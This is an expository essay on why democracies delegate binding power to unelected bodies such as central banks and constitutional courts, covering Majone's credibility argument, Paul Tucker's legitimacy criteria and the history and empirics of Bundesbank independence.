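# Independent central banks and constitutional courts as precedents for delegated expert authority

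## Why democracies give binding decisions to unelected bodies

In most democracies, unelected officials make some of the decisions that bind everyone. A central bank sets the interest rate at which commercial banks borrow, which affects prices, wages and employment. A constitutional court can strike down a statute that a parliament passed by a large majority. Political scientists call such bodies non-majoritarian institutions. Central banks and constitutional courts are the best-established examples, and people who want experts to hold authority over the transition to advanced AI cite them as precedents. How far the precedent applies depends on why democracies set up these bodies and what made the arrangement acceptable. Much of the theory on both questions comes from the Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone.

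*Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) gives a common definition of such institutions. They hold specialised public authority separate from that of other institutions, and they are neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. A department inside a ministry does not qualify, because a minister can tell its staff what to do. An independent central bank does, because it has its own power over money and the finance minister does not run it. Countries differ in how far they protect the bank from government instructions. Elster (1994), in *Constitutional Courts and Central Banks*, noted that the Czech constitution forbade the government to instruct the bank, while Norway required only that any instruction become public. A constitutional court also qualifies, because it has the power to review laws and no minister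 directs its judgments.

The definition also covers many other bodies, including competition authorities, audit offices and ombudsmen. *Non-majoritarian Institutions and Representation* (Bovens and Schillemans, 2020) cites an inventory of almost 500 independent regulators in almost 100 countries. Of these regulators, 85 per cent dated from the 1990s or 2000s.

### Two logics of delegation

In the standard vocabulary, which comes from economics, a principal hands some of its power to an agent, who exercises it on the principal's behalf. Thatcher and Stone Sweet list four reasons why elected politicians might do this: to make their promises believable, to obtain expertise, to save time on detailed rule-making, and to let someone else take the blame for unpopular policies. *Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone 2001) uses a simpler division between efficiency and credibility.

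The familiar reason for delegating is efficiency. Legislators have little time, and agreement gets harder to reach as a bill becomes more specific and everyone can see who will bear the burden. They therefore settle the general terms and leave the details to specialists. On this view, a good agent does what the principal would have done with more time and knowledge. The literature calls any gap between the two an agency loss, which the principal can close through appointments, budgets, monitoring, and the power to overrule.

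In *The regulatory state and its legitimacy problems* (1998), Majone argued that the need for expertise does not fully explain delegation. Elected politicians write extremely detailed tax law without handing it to an agency, and ministries and parliamentary committees hire experts whenever they want them. Saving time and avoiding blame are also real motives, but they are old ones, so they do not explain why European governments delegated rarely in the past and so readily by the 1990s. Majone's explanation was that governments had come to need credible commitments, meaning promises that others believe because the promiser has given up the means to break them easily.

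Elected governments find it hard to make credible long-term promises because they hold power for a limited term and one legislature cannot bind the next. Majone's example is a privatised water or electricity company. Its pipes and cables have no other use once they are in the ground, so politicians can then please households by holding prices below the company's long-run costs. The company foresees this and does not build. Something similar seems to have happened in the United States, where cities regulated utilities throughout the nineteenth century. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states created utility commissions. According to one historical account, they did so to stop cities from imposing terms that would scare off investment.

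In Majone's second logic of delegation, the aim is credibility, and the delegate is valuable because the principal cannot redirect it. A commission that took instructions from city hall would be useless for that purpose. Majone called such a delegate a trustee and the relation a fiduciary one, and he argued in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* that the fiduciary principle should be the central element in how such institutions work. Independence is therefore the reason to delegate under this logic, rather than a drawback to keep within bounds, as it is under the first.

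Thatcher and Stone Sweet propose placing a body on the scale between agent and trustee by its "zone of discretion", which is all the powers its principals have delegated minus the instruments they keep for shaping or annulling the results. A trustee's zone is almost unlimited. They admit that nobody has settled where on the scale an agent becomes a trustee, and one body can be both. The European Court of Justice is a trustee when it interprets the Union's founding treaty, because its rulings bind the member states that created it and they have little formal control over it. It is closer to an agent when it interprets an ordinary EU regulation, since the Union's legislators can correct it by passing another one.

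### Why a sensible government breaks a sensible promise

The utility company's problem is a case of time inconsistency: the best policy to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out tomorrow. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the general argument, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the monetary case into a form simple enough to work by hand. Suppose that a government wants to keep the following loss as low as possible:

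L = π²/2 − λ(π − πe)

Here π is inflation in per cent and πe is the inflation the public expected when it agreed wages. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster than inflation itself. The second is the benefit of unexpected inflation. Workers and employers have already fixed wages in money terms, so unexpected inflation lowers real wages and firms hire more people. The number λ measures how much the government values the extra employment, and is 5 in this example.

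If the government announces zero inflation and the public believes it, then πe = 0. Once wages are fixed, the government's loss is π²/2 − 5π, which is lowest where its slope, π − 5, equals zero, at 5 per cent inflation. The government is better off breaking its promise, because its loss is then 12.5 − 25 = −12.5 (a gain), compared with 0 if it keeps its promise.

The public can do the same calculation. Expected inflation is already fixed when the government chooses π and does not affect the slope, so 5 per cent is the government's best choice whatever people expect. People therefore expect 5 per cent and build it into their wages. The government delivers 5 per cent, surprises nobody, creates no extra jobs, and bears a loss of 12.5.

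| Government's loss | Public expects 0% | Public expects 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation turns out at 0% | 0 | 25 |
| Inflation turns out at 5% | −12.5 | 12.5 |

In either column, the government does better in the lower row, so it always chooses that row. But the public's forecast is right only in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and the government would much prefer the top-left. It cannot get there while it remains free to choose. The result is 12.5 if each side makes its best reply to the other, but 0 if the government loses the ability to choose 5 per cent. This problem differs from the ones that an expert agent solves, because nobody in the example has made a mistake that better advice could correct.

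A government could give up its ability to create surprise inflation by writing a rule into law. Elster thinks this is a poor option, since a simple rule cannot cope with unforeseen events and a rule that covered every contingency would be impossibly complex. The alternative is to give the discretion to somebody who is less tempted to use it. Suppose the governor of the central bank puts a weight of 1 on surprise inflation where the government puts 5. By the same arithmetic, the governor delivers 1 per cent, the public expects 1 per cent, and the loss by the government's own measure is 0.5. This works only if the governor is out of the government's reach, because a governor who took instructions would deliver 5 per cent, and wage-setters would know it. Elster mentions that Norway had a similar reason for putting its central bank, founded in 1816, in Trondheim, several hundred miles from the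 capital.

The example leaves out a lot, including oil shocks. It also assumes the game is played only once, whereas Barro and Gordon's paper was largely about repeated games. A government that will face the same wage-setters next year may keep inflation down to protect its reputation, though usually not to zero. Reputation is therefore an alternative to delegation, at least when the game repeats. Whether independent central banks lower inflation in practice is a separate, empirical question.

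A more serious problem is that the example assumes a single loss function for the whole country, when in practice inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors. Elster quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip, "In politics people only try to bind others, not themselves." He describes the American constitution's ban on paper money issued by the states as an elite minority protecting itself from the majority. Even founders who sincerely mean to bind themselves also bind later generations, who were not consulted. Elster still uses the idea of a people binding itself, but he calls it a fiction and says that it becomes implausible in some cases.

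Constitutional courts fit the model less well than central banks. Elster gives two reasons for a polity to bind itself, time inconsistency and sudden passion, and a constitutional court mainly guards against the second. It enforces commitments made in a calm moment, such as respecting the rights of a minority, when a frightened or angry majority wants to break them. But a text about rights needs far more interpretation than an inflation target. Elster writes that clear violations may go unpunished without a court, but that judges may also set aside laws that are on their face perfectly compatible with the constitution, and so act as a third chamber of parliament. A table like the one above cannot show whether a court has decided correctly.

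### Does delegation follow the theory?

Majone's distinction seems to imply that legislators will place controls on a body when they delegate for efficiency but leave it alone when they delegate for credibility. In *Efficiency or Credibility?*, Franchino (2002) looked for this pattern in the powers of the European Commission, the EU's executive. He devised a method for telling the two motives apart and, across 601 provisions of secondary legislation (laws made under the EU's treaties), correlated the Commission's powers with the constraints that the statutes placed on them.

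In general, the constraints were more likely to accompany delegation for credibility than delegation for efficiency. This is the opposite of what Majone would expect, and Franchino called it surprising. But constraints that make it easier for national authorities to control the Commission were, as expected, more likely to accompany delegation for efficiency.

Most of the theory could still be right if many of Franchino's constraints were criteria fixed in advance by statute. Such criteria hold a delegate to the original bargain, so a trustee can have a tight mandate and still be a trustee. The commitment is threatened only when a committee of national officials can intervene case by case, because it can then hold the delegate to whatever governments want at the time. But this interpretation was made after the fact, and the simple version of the theory, in which a trustee gets a free hand,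 looks wrong.

In the same year, Fabrizio Gilardi reached a result more favorable to Majone. He scored the independence of thirty-three regulators and found that the need for credibility explained a good deal of the variation between them. Economic regulators tended to be more independent, although this depended on how many political actors in a country could veto a policy change. Neither test included constitutional courts, so for them the theory rests on argument and cases.

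### What makes the arrangement acceptable

Politicians' reasons for delegating do not by themselves give anyone else a reason to accept the result. Majone writes that elected principals can transfer their powers to an unelected body but not their legitimacy, and that this loss of legitimacy may be the greatest drawback of delegating. The body has to earn acceptance in some other way, and he sets out conditions under which it can.

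The task should be narrow and precise, so that the body can be judged by whether it meets its objective. A body with six objectives can always excuse missing one by pointing to another. The task should also be to increase efficiency, meaning to make society as a whole better off, rather than to redistribute from some people to others. Majone regards the balance between efficiency and equity as a value judgement that belongs to electoral politics. He acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice, since an environmental rule may close factories and blocking a merger may upset a government's industrial policy. Where such side effects are large, he says, only politicians who answer to voters should resolve the conflict.

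This is probably the weakest of his conditions, because so many policies that seem technical leave some people worse off. Central banks are the obvious example. Elster warns that a rigid governor can create unemployment, and Bovens and Schillemans note that the European Central Bank's bond purchases after 2015 drew complaints that they endangered pension systems in the northern member states.

The remaining condition is accountability by means other than elections. Majone puts most weight on a duty to give reasons, because courts and critics cannot assess a decision without published reasons. American agencies have had to follow set procedures since the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and judges later relied on its reason-giving requirements to review agency rulemaking closely. His counter-example is Britain in the 1990s, where new utility regulators answered to Parliament in theory,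 but the law gave them an incentive not to state clear criteria or reasons, because courts would then have nothing to review. Majone also includes accountability for results, which depends on the narrow mandate because results have to be measured against a known objective.

Political scientists often use Fritz Scharpf's distinction between input legitimacy, the acceptance a decision earns by how and by whom it was made, and output legitimacy, the acceptance it earns by its results. Unelected bodies lack an electoral mandate, the strongest kind of input legitimacy. According to Bovens and Schillemans, they rely partly on impartial, lawful and technically sound procedure (which some writers treat as a third category, throughput legitimacy), but most of all on output legitimacy.

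Basing an institution's legitimacy on its results is risky, and Majone himself became much more pessimistic about it. In the 1990s he thought non-majoritarian institutions raised relatively minor problems, though he expected doubts to grow as their role did. By 2014, in *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default*, he thought this had happened in the European Union. The Commission had taken on so many functions that nobody could judge its overall performance. The central bank had once seemed manageable because regular inflation statistics gave an unambiguous measure of its success, but the euro crisis drew it and the Commission into supervising the budgets of indebted countries. Majone now feared a "default" of democracy, where he had earlier seen at most a deficit. He also took up the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset's old argument that a long breakdown of effectiveness endangers even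 a legitimate system, and that a new system which disappoints people early may never become legitimate.

Results also take time to appear. *The crisis of long-termism*, an article about the EU's independent institutions, describes how they built their authority on the claim that they pursue distant goals better than elected governments do. It argues that this claim looks increasingly outdated in a period of volatility and rule by emergency measures.

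### Four ways to take power back

Majone's last requirement is that overriding the body should be "neither too easy nor too difficult" for elected politicians who think it has gone wrong. If they can interfere at will, the body is not independent and its promises are no more credible than the government's. Its legitimacy suffers, however, if interference is nearly impossible. A body can be easy to reverse in one respect and very hard to reverse in another, so it helps to distinguish four levels of revocability.

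The mildest is to remove the officials. When Majone wrote in 1998, American presidents could not dismiss members of independent commissions over policy disagreements, because the Supreme Court had barred such dismissals in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Removing officials does not undo their past decisions, but the threat of removal can influence future ones.

Politicians may instead be able to override a single decision while leaving the body in place. Majone's model is the German Cartel Office. If it forbids a merger, the firms can apply to the economics minister, who must weigh the damage to competition against the advantages for the whole economy, after obtaining the opinion of another independent body, the Monopoly Commission. One minister overrode the office to allow the merger of Daimler-Benz and the aerospace firm MBB, but the procedure makes the interference plain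 to everyone, and ministers rarely use it. Some countries have applied the idea to courts. The Romanian constitution that Elster described in 1994 let parliament overrule the constitutional court by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In Austria the legislature could get around the court by amending the constitution, and once did so to save a law on Vienna's taxis.

Repealing the mandate goes further, because it changes or abolishes the body's powers. The difficulty of doing this varies enormously. An ordinary parliamentary majority could rewrite the law behind Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and Majone thought this was why even such an independent bank had to stay broadly in line with elected politicians in the long run. The European Central Bank rests on a treaty that, with minor exceptions, member states can amend only unanimously. A few constitutions contain clauses that no amendment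 may change, and the mandate of a court that enforces one of these clauses cannot lawfully be repealed.

The last level is the ability to undo a decision's effects, which the other three do not guarantee. A parliament can sack a governor, reverse an interest-rate decision and rewrite the bank's statute within a year, but the firms that failed in the meantime will stay closed. Elster makes the same point about courts, where amendment is slow and "irreversible damage may have been done" by the time it succeeds. Majone's rule about overrides has no counterpart here. He was writing about merger decisions and discharge permits, where a later decision can usually repair most of the harm, so he had little reason to ask what would make an unelected body legitimate when the harm cannot be repaired.

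## Paul Tucker's tests for unelected power

Majone drew many of his examples from regulators of mergers, utilities and pollution. During and after the financial crisis of 2007–8, central banks acted on a larger scale, deciding which banks to keep afloat and buying enormous quantities of government bonds and other assets. Paul Tucker held senior posts at the Bank of England until 2013, finally as deputy governor. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he asked whether officials like him should have so much power, and on what terms. He answered with a set of tests far more detailed than Majone's.

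### Governors whom nobody can vote out

In an essay for The Regulatory Review, *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that representative democracy lets citizens separate what they think of the government of the day from what they think of the system. All governments fail at something, but voters then replace them and the system survives. Central bankers and regulators also fail, but voters cannot remove them. "British citizens couldn't vote me out," Tucker told an audience at Brown University, as The Brown Daily Herald (2018) reported. Unelected officials' failures therefore count against the system itself, and he expects trust in it to decline slowly.

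This is why he does not rest his case on output legitimacy. An institution needs legitimacy most when its results are bad.

His tests apply only to independent agencies. He counts an agency as independent only if it controls its own policy instruments, its policymakers have job security, and it does not depend on politicians for an annual budget. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock markets, does not qualify because Congress votes on its budget every year. An agency that qualifies has instrument independence, meaning it can choose how to pursue its aim, but not goal independence, because the law sets that aim.

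### Why expertise and legal review are not enough

Tucker agrees that independent agencies need experts, but he rejects the common argument that they should be insulated because their subject is too technical for politicians. A government could ask an independent panel to publish its advice and leave the decision to a minister, whom voters could still remove. On questions of value, according to Five Books' *Unelected Power*, experts may help to frame the question but are no better qualified than anyone else to answer it.

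The case for taking a decision away from politicians has to rest on something that advising them cannot provide. For Tucker, as for Majone, this is credible commitment. Tucker also accepts fairness in individual cases as a reason to insulate decision-makers from politics. That reason covers judges, but he does not think it can justify a power to issue general rules.

By itself, however, the commitment argument would justify delegating almost any part of government, since nearly all of them have trouble keeping long-term promises. Tucker notes that the economist Alan Blinder once floated the idea of handing far more of government to agencies like the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Most of Tucker's tests are therefore meant to limit the commitment argument.

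Tucker thinks courts are needed to keep agencies within the law, but that legal checks cannot cure a democratic deficit. A court can stop an agency from exceeding its powers or acting arbitrarily, but it cannot supply a political decision that the legislature never made. American courts let Congress delegate if the statute contains an "intelligible principle", but he thinks they have made the phrase meaningless. For example, the Federal Communications Commission has to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity". A judge who reviews its decisions against those words can defer to the commission's policy or impose another, and either way unelected officials set the policy.

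American competition law is Tucker's main example. The statutes are vague, and some decades ago judges replaced one school of economic doctrine with another. The economist Luigi Zingales, replying to Diane Coyle's critical review of Tucker's book, writes that the older doctrine treated concentrated business power as a political danger as well as an economic one, while the newer doctrine dealt only with economic effects. According to Zingales, Tucker does not necessarily disagree with the new doctrine but objects that a consensus of experts introduced it, when Congress should have debated and decided the matter.

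### The seven criteria

Tucker would let a legislature insulate an agency only after wide public debate and only if seven conditions hold. The economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz reprint the full list in *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, published by Money and Banking.

The legislature has to be able to specify the goal. This rules out instructions like the one to America's energy regulator to keep charges "just and reasonable". An agency with such a vague goal ends up choosing its own, and nobody can tell whether it has kept the promise it was set up to keep.

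Society's preferences must also be reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. Tucker contrasts financial stability, which nobody seriously opposes, with environmental policy, which divides the public. Insulating an environmental agency from politics would entrench one side's current view and prevent the other side from changing it, which is hard to describe as a commitment by the public as a whole.

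Delegation must also solve a problem of commitment. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz think the SEC did not have a serious one for most of its history, when its main work was making companies disclose their accounts and enforcing the law. But Tucker defines the problem broadly. Jens van 't Klooster points out in a review of *Unelected Power* that Tucker thinks a government can lack credibility merely because it is likely to change its view of the public interest. This makes the test easy to meet, since changing course is much of what voters elect new governments to do, so the other criteria have to rule out most cases.

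People must confidently expect the policy instruments to work, and there must be experts outside the agency who can judge how it uses them. Ordinary interest-rate policy probably passes. In 2018 Cecchetti and Schoenholtz were less sure about large asset purchases and about rules meant to protect the financial system as a whole, whose effects nobody could yet predict reliably. An agency with unproven tools is experimenting, and Tucker counts policy by trial and error among the values of democracy.

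Most of the controversy is about his next condition, which bars independent agencies from making big choices about distribution or society's values, or choices that materially shift political power. He gives tax and social security as examples of what to leave to politicians. The condition resembles Majone's line between efficiency and redistribution, but it allows an agency's decisions to affect people's incomes. Van 't Klooster reads it as requiring the mandate to specify what officials should do when they face such a choice.

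The legislature must be capable of oversight, which for Tucker means asking both whether officials are doing their job well and whether the job is still the right one. Oversight can fail in bank supervision, which Tucker calls a "trust us" regime, because supervisors insist that they cannot publish the condition of individual banks. A parliamentary committee therefore finds out that supervision was poor only after a bank has collapsed.

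Tucker's last criterion is that society must be able to give officials esteem for sticking to the goal. The standard theory simply assumes a governor with little taste for surprise inflation. It doesn't explain why a real official, whom politicians cannot easily dismiss, would pursue a goal that somebody else set. Drawing on work by the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, Tucker argues that politicians want to be popular at the next election, while technocrats want a professional and public reputation for doing their job. If such a reputation is worth little in a particular country, legal independence will free officials from politicians without giving them a reason to pursue the mandate.

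### How to design the body

An agency that passes these tests can still be badly designed, so Tucker adds a long set of precepts. Legislators should write an objective that outsiders can monitor and the public can broadly understand. If there are several, legislators should rank them so that officials satisfy the first before turning to the second. A precise objective also limits what politicians can achieve through appointments, because a new governor inherits the previous governor's target.

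Politicians may keep a power to override the agency, but only if the statute spells it out and they use it openly. Majone's German merger procedure works much the same way. Philip Wallach, who reviewed the book for The American Interest, explains that the purpose is to make politicians who want to break a settled commitment do so in a visible confrontation, for which voters can punish them.

Tucker argues that a committee should make the agency's decisions by deliberating and then voting, with one vote per member. He hopes that members will stop one another from replacing the legislature's goals with their own, and that their published disagreements will help public debate. Terms should be long and staggered. If nine members serve nine-year terms and one term ends each year, a government that lasts four years fills four seats, one short of a majority. Appointments should also need a "dual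 key", the agreement of more than one elected politician, so that a president or prime minister cannot fill even those four seats with allies.

The agency should publish the principles it intends to follow in using its discretion. It should also release enough data for independent researchers to check its forecasts and its estimates of costs and benefits after the event. Tucker contrasts this with central banks before the crisis, which had not set out in advance how they would lend to troubled banks as lenders of last resort.

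Tucker pays particular attention to emergencies, where an agency may be the only body able to act quickly. If a measure is within the agency's legal powers but legislators and the public never remotely contemplated it, officials should try to consult senior elected politicians first. He thinks the European Central Bank should have done this during the euro crisis. Only the legislature, or ministers acting under powers it has given them, may grant an agency new powers. The grant must make clear whether the agency can use those powers independently or needs political approval for each decision. It may not contradict the agency's purpose or any limit that legislators meant to be absolute. A government that wants to suspend the agency's independence during a disaster must pass a formal, public measure to do so.

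### A body that fails the tests

Cecchetti and Schoenholtz applied the criteria to three American financial agencies, of which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau most clearly fails them. Congress created it after the crisis to protect borrowers and other customers of financial firms. In 2018, when they wrote, it had a single director, whom the president could dismiss only for cause, meaning for stated failings and not for disagreement over policy. It drew its money from the Federal Reserve and largely set its own budget, so it was about as insulated as an American agency can be.

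Cecchetti and Schoenholtz found little to justify this. Political disputes over consumer protection are intense, so preferences were not stable. The bureau was too new for anyone to regard its methods as settled, and it was unclear what criteria legislators should use to judge its performance. Tucker reached the same conclusion. He considered its objectives vague and conflicting, and thought its one policymaker had too much power.

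The bureau's history already supported his argument for committees. In November 2017, a year after the presidential election, the president's budget director took over as acting head, and the bureau's policy changed sharply. Replacing one person was enough to change it, whereas a committee with staggered terms would have changed more slowly. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ended the director's protection from dismissal, objecting in particular to concentrating power in a single head.

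Tucker distinguishes legitimacy problems that legislators could fix from those they could not, and the bureau seems to have had both kinds. Congress could have appointed a committee and ranked the objectives, but no law could have made the parties agree about consumer protection. Tucker advises keeping a field under political control if it cannot meet the criteria.

### Are the tests too strict?

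Cecchetti and Schoenholtz also found that the Federal Reserve fell short, because its goals had no order of priority and its duty to keep the financial system resilient had no measurable target. They still thought the argument for its independence compelling, which is a problem for Tucker because he presents his conditions as necessary. Van 't Klooster counts between 17 and more than 40 conditions, depending on how the sub-clauses are treated, and calls it "implausibly restrictive" to require an agency to meet them all. For example, one precept forbids ruinous fines, but it is hard to believe that a power to impose them would make an otherwise sound agency illegitimate. He suggests treating the list as sufficient, so that an agency that meets all of it is legitimate, but one that misses some of it may be legitimate too.

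If the conditions are only sufficient, central banks can fail some of them and still be legitimate, but so can the consumer bureau, and Tucker loses his case against it. Wallach offers a middle course, in which the criteria are best practice for legislators who are going to delegate anyway. Some of Tucker's own remarks fit this. In an interview for Chicago Booth's *The Reluctant Central Banker*, he said that he would "shrink" technocracy "a bit", which does not suggest that he wants to abolish every agency that fails a detailed requirement. The most sensible reading is probably that the main criteria are necessary and the finer precepts are not, though Tucker does not draw the line there himself.

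Even then, the ban on big distributional choices is a problem. Central banks hold inflation down by slowing the economy, which keeps some people out of work. Van 't Klooster also cites Bank of England estimates that its asset purchases raised the wealth of the poorest tenth of households by about £3,000 and that of the wealthiest by an average of £350,000. Dietsch (2019), in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, concludes that taking the ban seriously would mean repealing central bank independence. He thinks this would be as undesirable as leaving the distributional effects unchecked, and looks for other institutional arrangements to manage them.

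Tucker replies that elected governments bear the final responsibility for these effects, and that tighter mandates can keep the large choices out of officials' hands. He argues that central banks should not steer credit towards favoured borrowers or lend to fundamentally insolvent firms. If they buy private assets at all, they should buy across as many sectors as possible and choose by formula. He also wants legislators to revise mandates more often. Van 't Klooster answers that frequent revision would defeat the purpose of independence, so a mandate can give only general guidance. Tucker's reply is fairly convincing on which assets to buy, but less so on interest rates, because no mandate could specify in advance how many jobs to give up for a faster fall in inflation.

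The economist Larry Summers raised a different objection with Tucker in 2017, arguing that independence was a cure for excessive inflation when the main problem had become too little inflation. Tucker answered that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus needed after 2008, because low interest rates anger savers, who tend to vote. He also argued that, whatever the level of inflation, creating money can work as a hidden tax, so a government that controlled it could raise revenue without asking the legislature. Summers's premise became outdated when inflation rose in 2021 and 2022. But the hidden tax argument is only a reason to keep control of money from ministers, and Tucker acknowledges that a committee of Congress could control it instead.

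### Whose preferences are settled?

Tucker's evidence for stable preferences is that nobody seriously calls for high and volatile inflation. That is true, but people who reject that extreme may still disagree about anything less extreme. A commentary in Phenomenal World (2021) observes that central banks protect creditors over debtors, and that the public may therefore doubt their claim to neutrality. Van 't Klooster adds that the narrow role Tucker gives central banks relies on contested assumptions about markets, including that governments can meet most of their economic aims through taxes and spending, without the central bank's help.

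Tucker has two answers. First, in what he calls a robustness test, he argues that conservatism, liberalism, republicanism and a moderate social democracy each give their followers reasons of their own to accept agencies that meet his principles. His second answer is about party politics. A Labour government made the Bank of England independent, although one would expect the right to grant independence and the left to resist it if it simply served creditors. Tucker also cites the position of the Italian Communist Party. He explains the left's support by electoral incentives. The right will not grant independence if it expects the left to manage money worse, because the left's failures help bring the right back to power. The left therefore has a reason to grant it. He adds that independence lasts only if it brings general benefits, such as sparing borrowers the extra interest that lenders charge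 to cover the risk of inflation. The party argument shows that support can cross party lines, but it does not quite show agreement on values, since on this account the left grants independence to protect its own chances of staying in office.

### Where technique ends and values begin

Tucker denies that politics and administration can be neatly separated. In his view, only politics can determine what counts as political, which is one reason he insists on public debate before any delegation. But this leaves his ban on value choices without a fixed meaning. Van 't Klooster raises the related question of how a decision to delegate can be undemocratic if a democracy made it properly.

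Tucker distinguishes between an agency's objectives and its methods. Coyle objected that time inconsistency would return if legislators could rewrite an agency's operating rules whenever they liked. Zingales replied that Tucker wants legislators to set only the objective, such as the inflation rate, and leave the methods to experts, and that legislators could not change the objective fast enough to help themselves at the next election. Coyle also doubted that politicians, who are among the people the public trusts least, could restore anyone's legitimacy. Zingales thought this low trust strengthened Tucker's case, because people lose faith in a system when officials they cannot remove make the controversial decisions.

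The line is clear for inflation because there is a numerical target to debate. Financial stability has no agreed equivalent, though Tucker suggests that politicians could specify how often they are prepared to risk a severe crisis. He doubts that American legislators would make such choices, because vague mandates save them time and let them blame the agency later. He considers this mismatch between their incentives and the country's political values the book's most important conclusion for American readers.

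Wallach is even more doubtful about what legislators do after something goes wrong. Tucker hopes for "democracy as watchfulness", but Wallach thinks "democracy as revenge" often follows a crisis. After the financial crisis, a bill to audit the Federal Reserve attracted 320 co-sponsors, and in 2010 Congress ordered a version of the audit. Its leading advocate, Representative Ron Paul, had published a book called *End the Fed* the year before, and he kept pressing for audits after that one appeared.

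## The Bundesbank and the European Central Bank

The German parliament could have revised the Bundesbank's mandate by a simple majority, but it left the bank's independence alone for four decades. The European Central Bank (ECB), which took over the Bundesbank's monetary powers in 1999, has a mandate that no single parliament can change.

### How the Bundesbank became hard to touch

The Bundesbank's independence began under Allied occupation, not as a German choice. The American and British military governments set up its predecessor, the Bank deutscher Länder, by law in March 1948 (Bundesbank 1998). An Allied commission had to consent to the bank's decisions. Berger and de Haan (1997), in *A State Within the State?*, argue that this subordination to foreigners protected the bank from the German government.

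When the Allies prepared to give up their powers in 1951, the finance minister, Fritz Schäffer, wanted to put the bank under the cabinet so that the government could make it finance job creation. The constitution allowed this, because it left the bank's status to ordinary legislation, and he had support from both the governing parties and the opposition. He failed mainly because a dispute over whether the federation or the states should control the bank was unresolved. Parliament temporarily extended the Allied arrangement, and the government gained only the right to suspend the bank's decisions for eight days.

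The real test came in 1955 and 1956, when the bank began raising interest rates while Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's coalition was planning heavy spending before the 1957 election. In March 1956 the government used its power of suspension for the first time. But the cabinet was divided. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, wanted to restrain inflation, and Schäffer had changed sides to keep the money he had saved for rearmament out of the election campaign. In May both ministers attended the bank's council and openly supported another rate rise.

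Adenauer replied in a speech to industrialists in the Gürzenich hall in Cologne, where he promised to discipline the bank and both ministers. Almost every German newspaper, the financial sector and even small-business groups sided with the bank, and the chancellor gave in within days. Berger and de Haan note that the defeat also helped him, since he could now blame the bank and his ministers for an unpopular policy.

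The Bundesbank Act of 1957 kept the bank's autonomy but extended the suspension period to two weeks. In exchange, the federal government got more influence over appointments. Adenauer replaced the bank's leadership with Karl Blessing, whom people considered closer to industry. But Blessing promised to pursue the same objectives, and by 1959 newspapers were reporting that the government regretted choosing him. The Act also allowed Adenauer to appoint enough directors to outvote the regional presidents on the council. He never did, partly because German parties expected to share such posts.

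In August 1965, a month before an election, the council voted ten to nine to raise its main rate despite ministers' objections. Several historians think the bank's tight policy and the recession that followed helped bring down Erhard, who was chancellor by then. Berger and de Haan examined the conflicts of the 1950s and 1960s, drawing partly on unpublished council minutes, and concluded that the bank always prevailed on interest rates.

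A survey that scored public trust in institutions on a scale of 3 gave the Bundesbank 2.1 and the federal government 0.6. AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, attributed this trust less to the bank's forecasting skill than to its long record of acting quickly against inflation. Tucker's argument about esteem fits this case well. The law that protected the bank was legally as easy to repeal in 1990 as in 1957, but repealing it had become very damaging politically.

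### Does independence lower inflation?

Germany's postwar inflation record was among the best in the industrial world, and in the early 1990s economists looked for the same link between central bank independence and low inflation in other countries. Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared sixteen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They scored each central bank by combining two earlier indices of legal independence, which covered factors such as who appointed the bank's officials and whether it had to lend to the government. They plotted these scores against average inflation from 1955 to 1988.

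The correlation between central bank independence and inflation was strong and negative. Germany and Switzerland, whose banks had the highest independence scores, had the lowest inflation. Growth and unemployment showed little relation to independence. Many economists took this to mean that independence lowered inflation without reducing output or employment, although sixteen data points cannot show which way the causation runs.

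Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti published a much larger study in 1992, covering 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They coded central bank statutes for the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal, the bank's objectives and the limits on lending to the government. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where practice often departed from the statute. In developing countries, the turnover of governors predicted inflation better than legal independence did. If governors with eight-year legal terms have been lasting only eighteen months, a new governor is unlikely to resist the finance minister.

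Later studies have found more evidence that legal independence matters. Garriga and Rodriguez studied more than a hundred developing countries and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, particularly in democracies. Newer indices also track each country's statute over time, so researchers can compare a country with its own past. Masciandaro and Romelli (2018), in *Beyond the Central Bank Independence Veil*, built such an index for 65 countries from 1972 to 2014. These comparisons still do not settle causation, because governments tend to reform their central banks after unusually high inflation, which would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

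The kind of independence also seems to matter. Berger and de Haan report that when de Haan split a well-known index into its parts, only instrument independence, and not the freedom to choose the goal, was significantly related to inflation. That supports Tucker's view that legislators can set the goal without losing the benefit of independence.

The American economist Adam Posen raised the most serious objection to the literature linking central bank independence to low inflation. He argued that a central bank will fight inflation only when a powerful coalition in society protects it, and that in industrial countries this coalition is the financial sector. Where the coalition is strong, it secures both an independent bank and low inflation, so the two appear together even if the statute has no effect. The same reasoning applies to a public that hates inflation, as many Germans did after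 two hyperinflations. On this account, a country that copied the Bundesbank Act without similar support for low inflation would gain very little.

The bank survived in 1956 because newspapers and financiers defended it, which partly supports Posen. But its independence came from the Allies and a dispute about federalism, at a time when German politicians of several parties wanted to end it. In 1965 and 1966 the bank was almost alone in criticising the government's spending, and it raised rates anyway. The statistical evidence for Posen is also fragile. De Haan and a colleague found that his measures of financial opposition to inflation predicted independence on one index but not on others.

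Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) later tested the role of political conditions directly in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* They argued that a new central bank law should have little effect where politicians already face strong checks, because policy is not very distorted there, or where they face almost none, because they will ignore the law. They found that inflation fell most between these extremes. If this is right, the law itself reduces inflation, but only with some support from the surrounding institutions.

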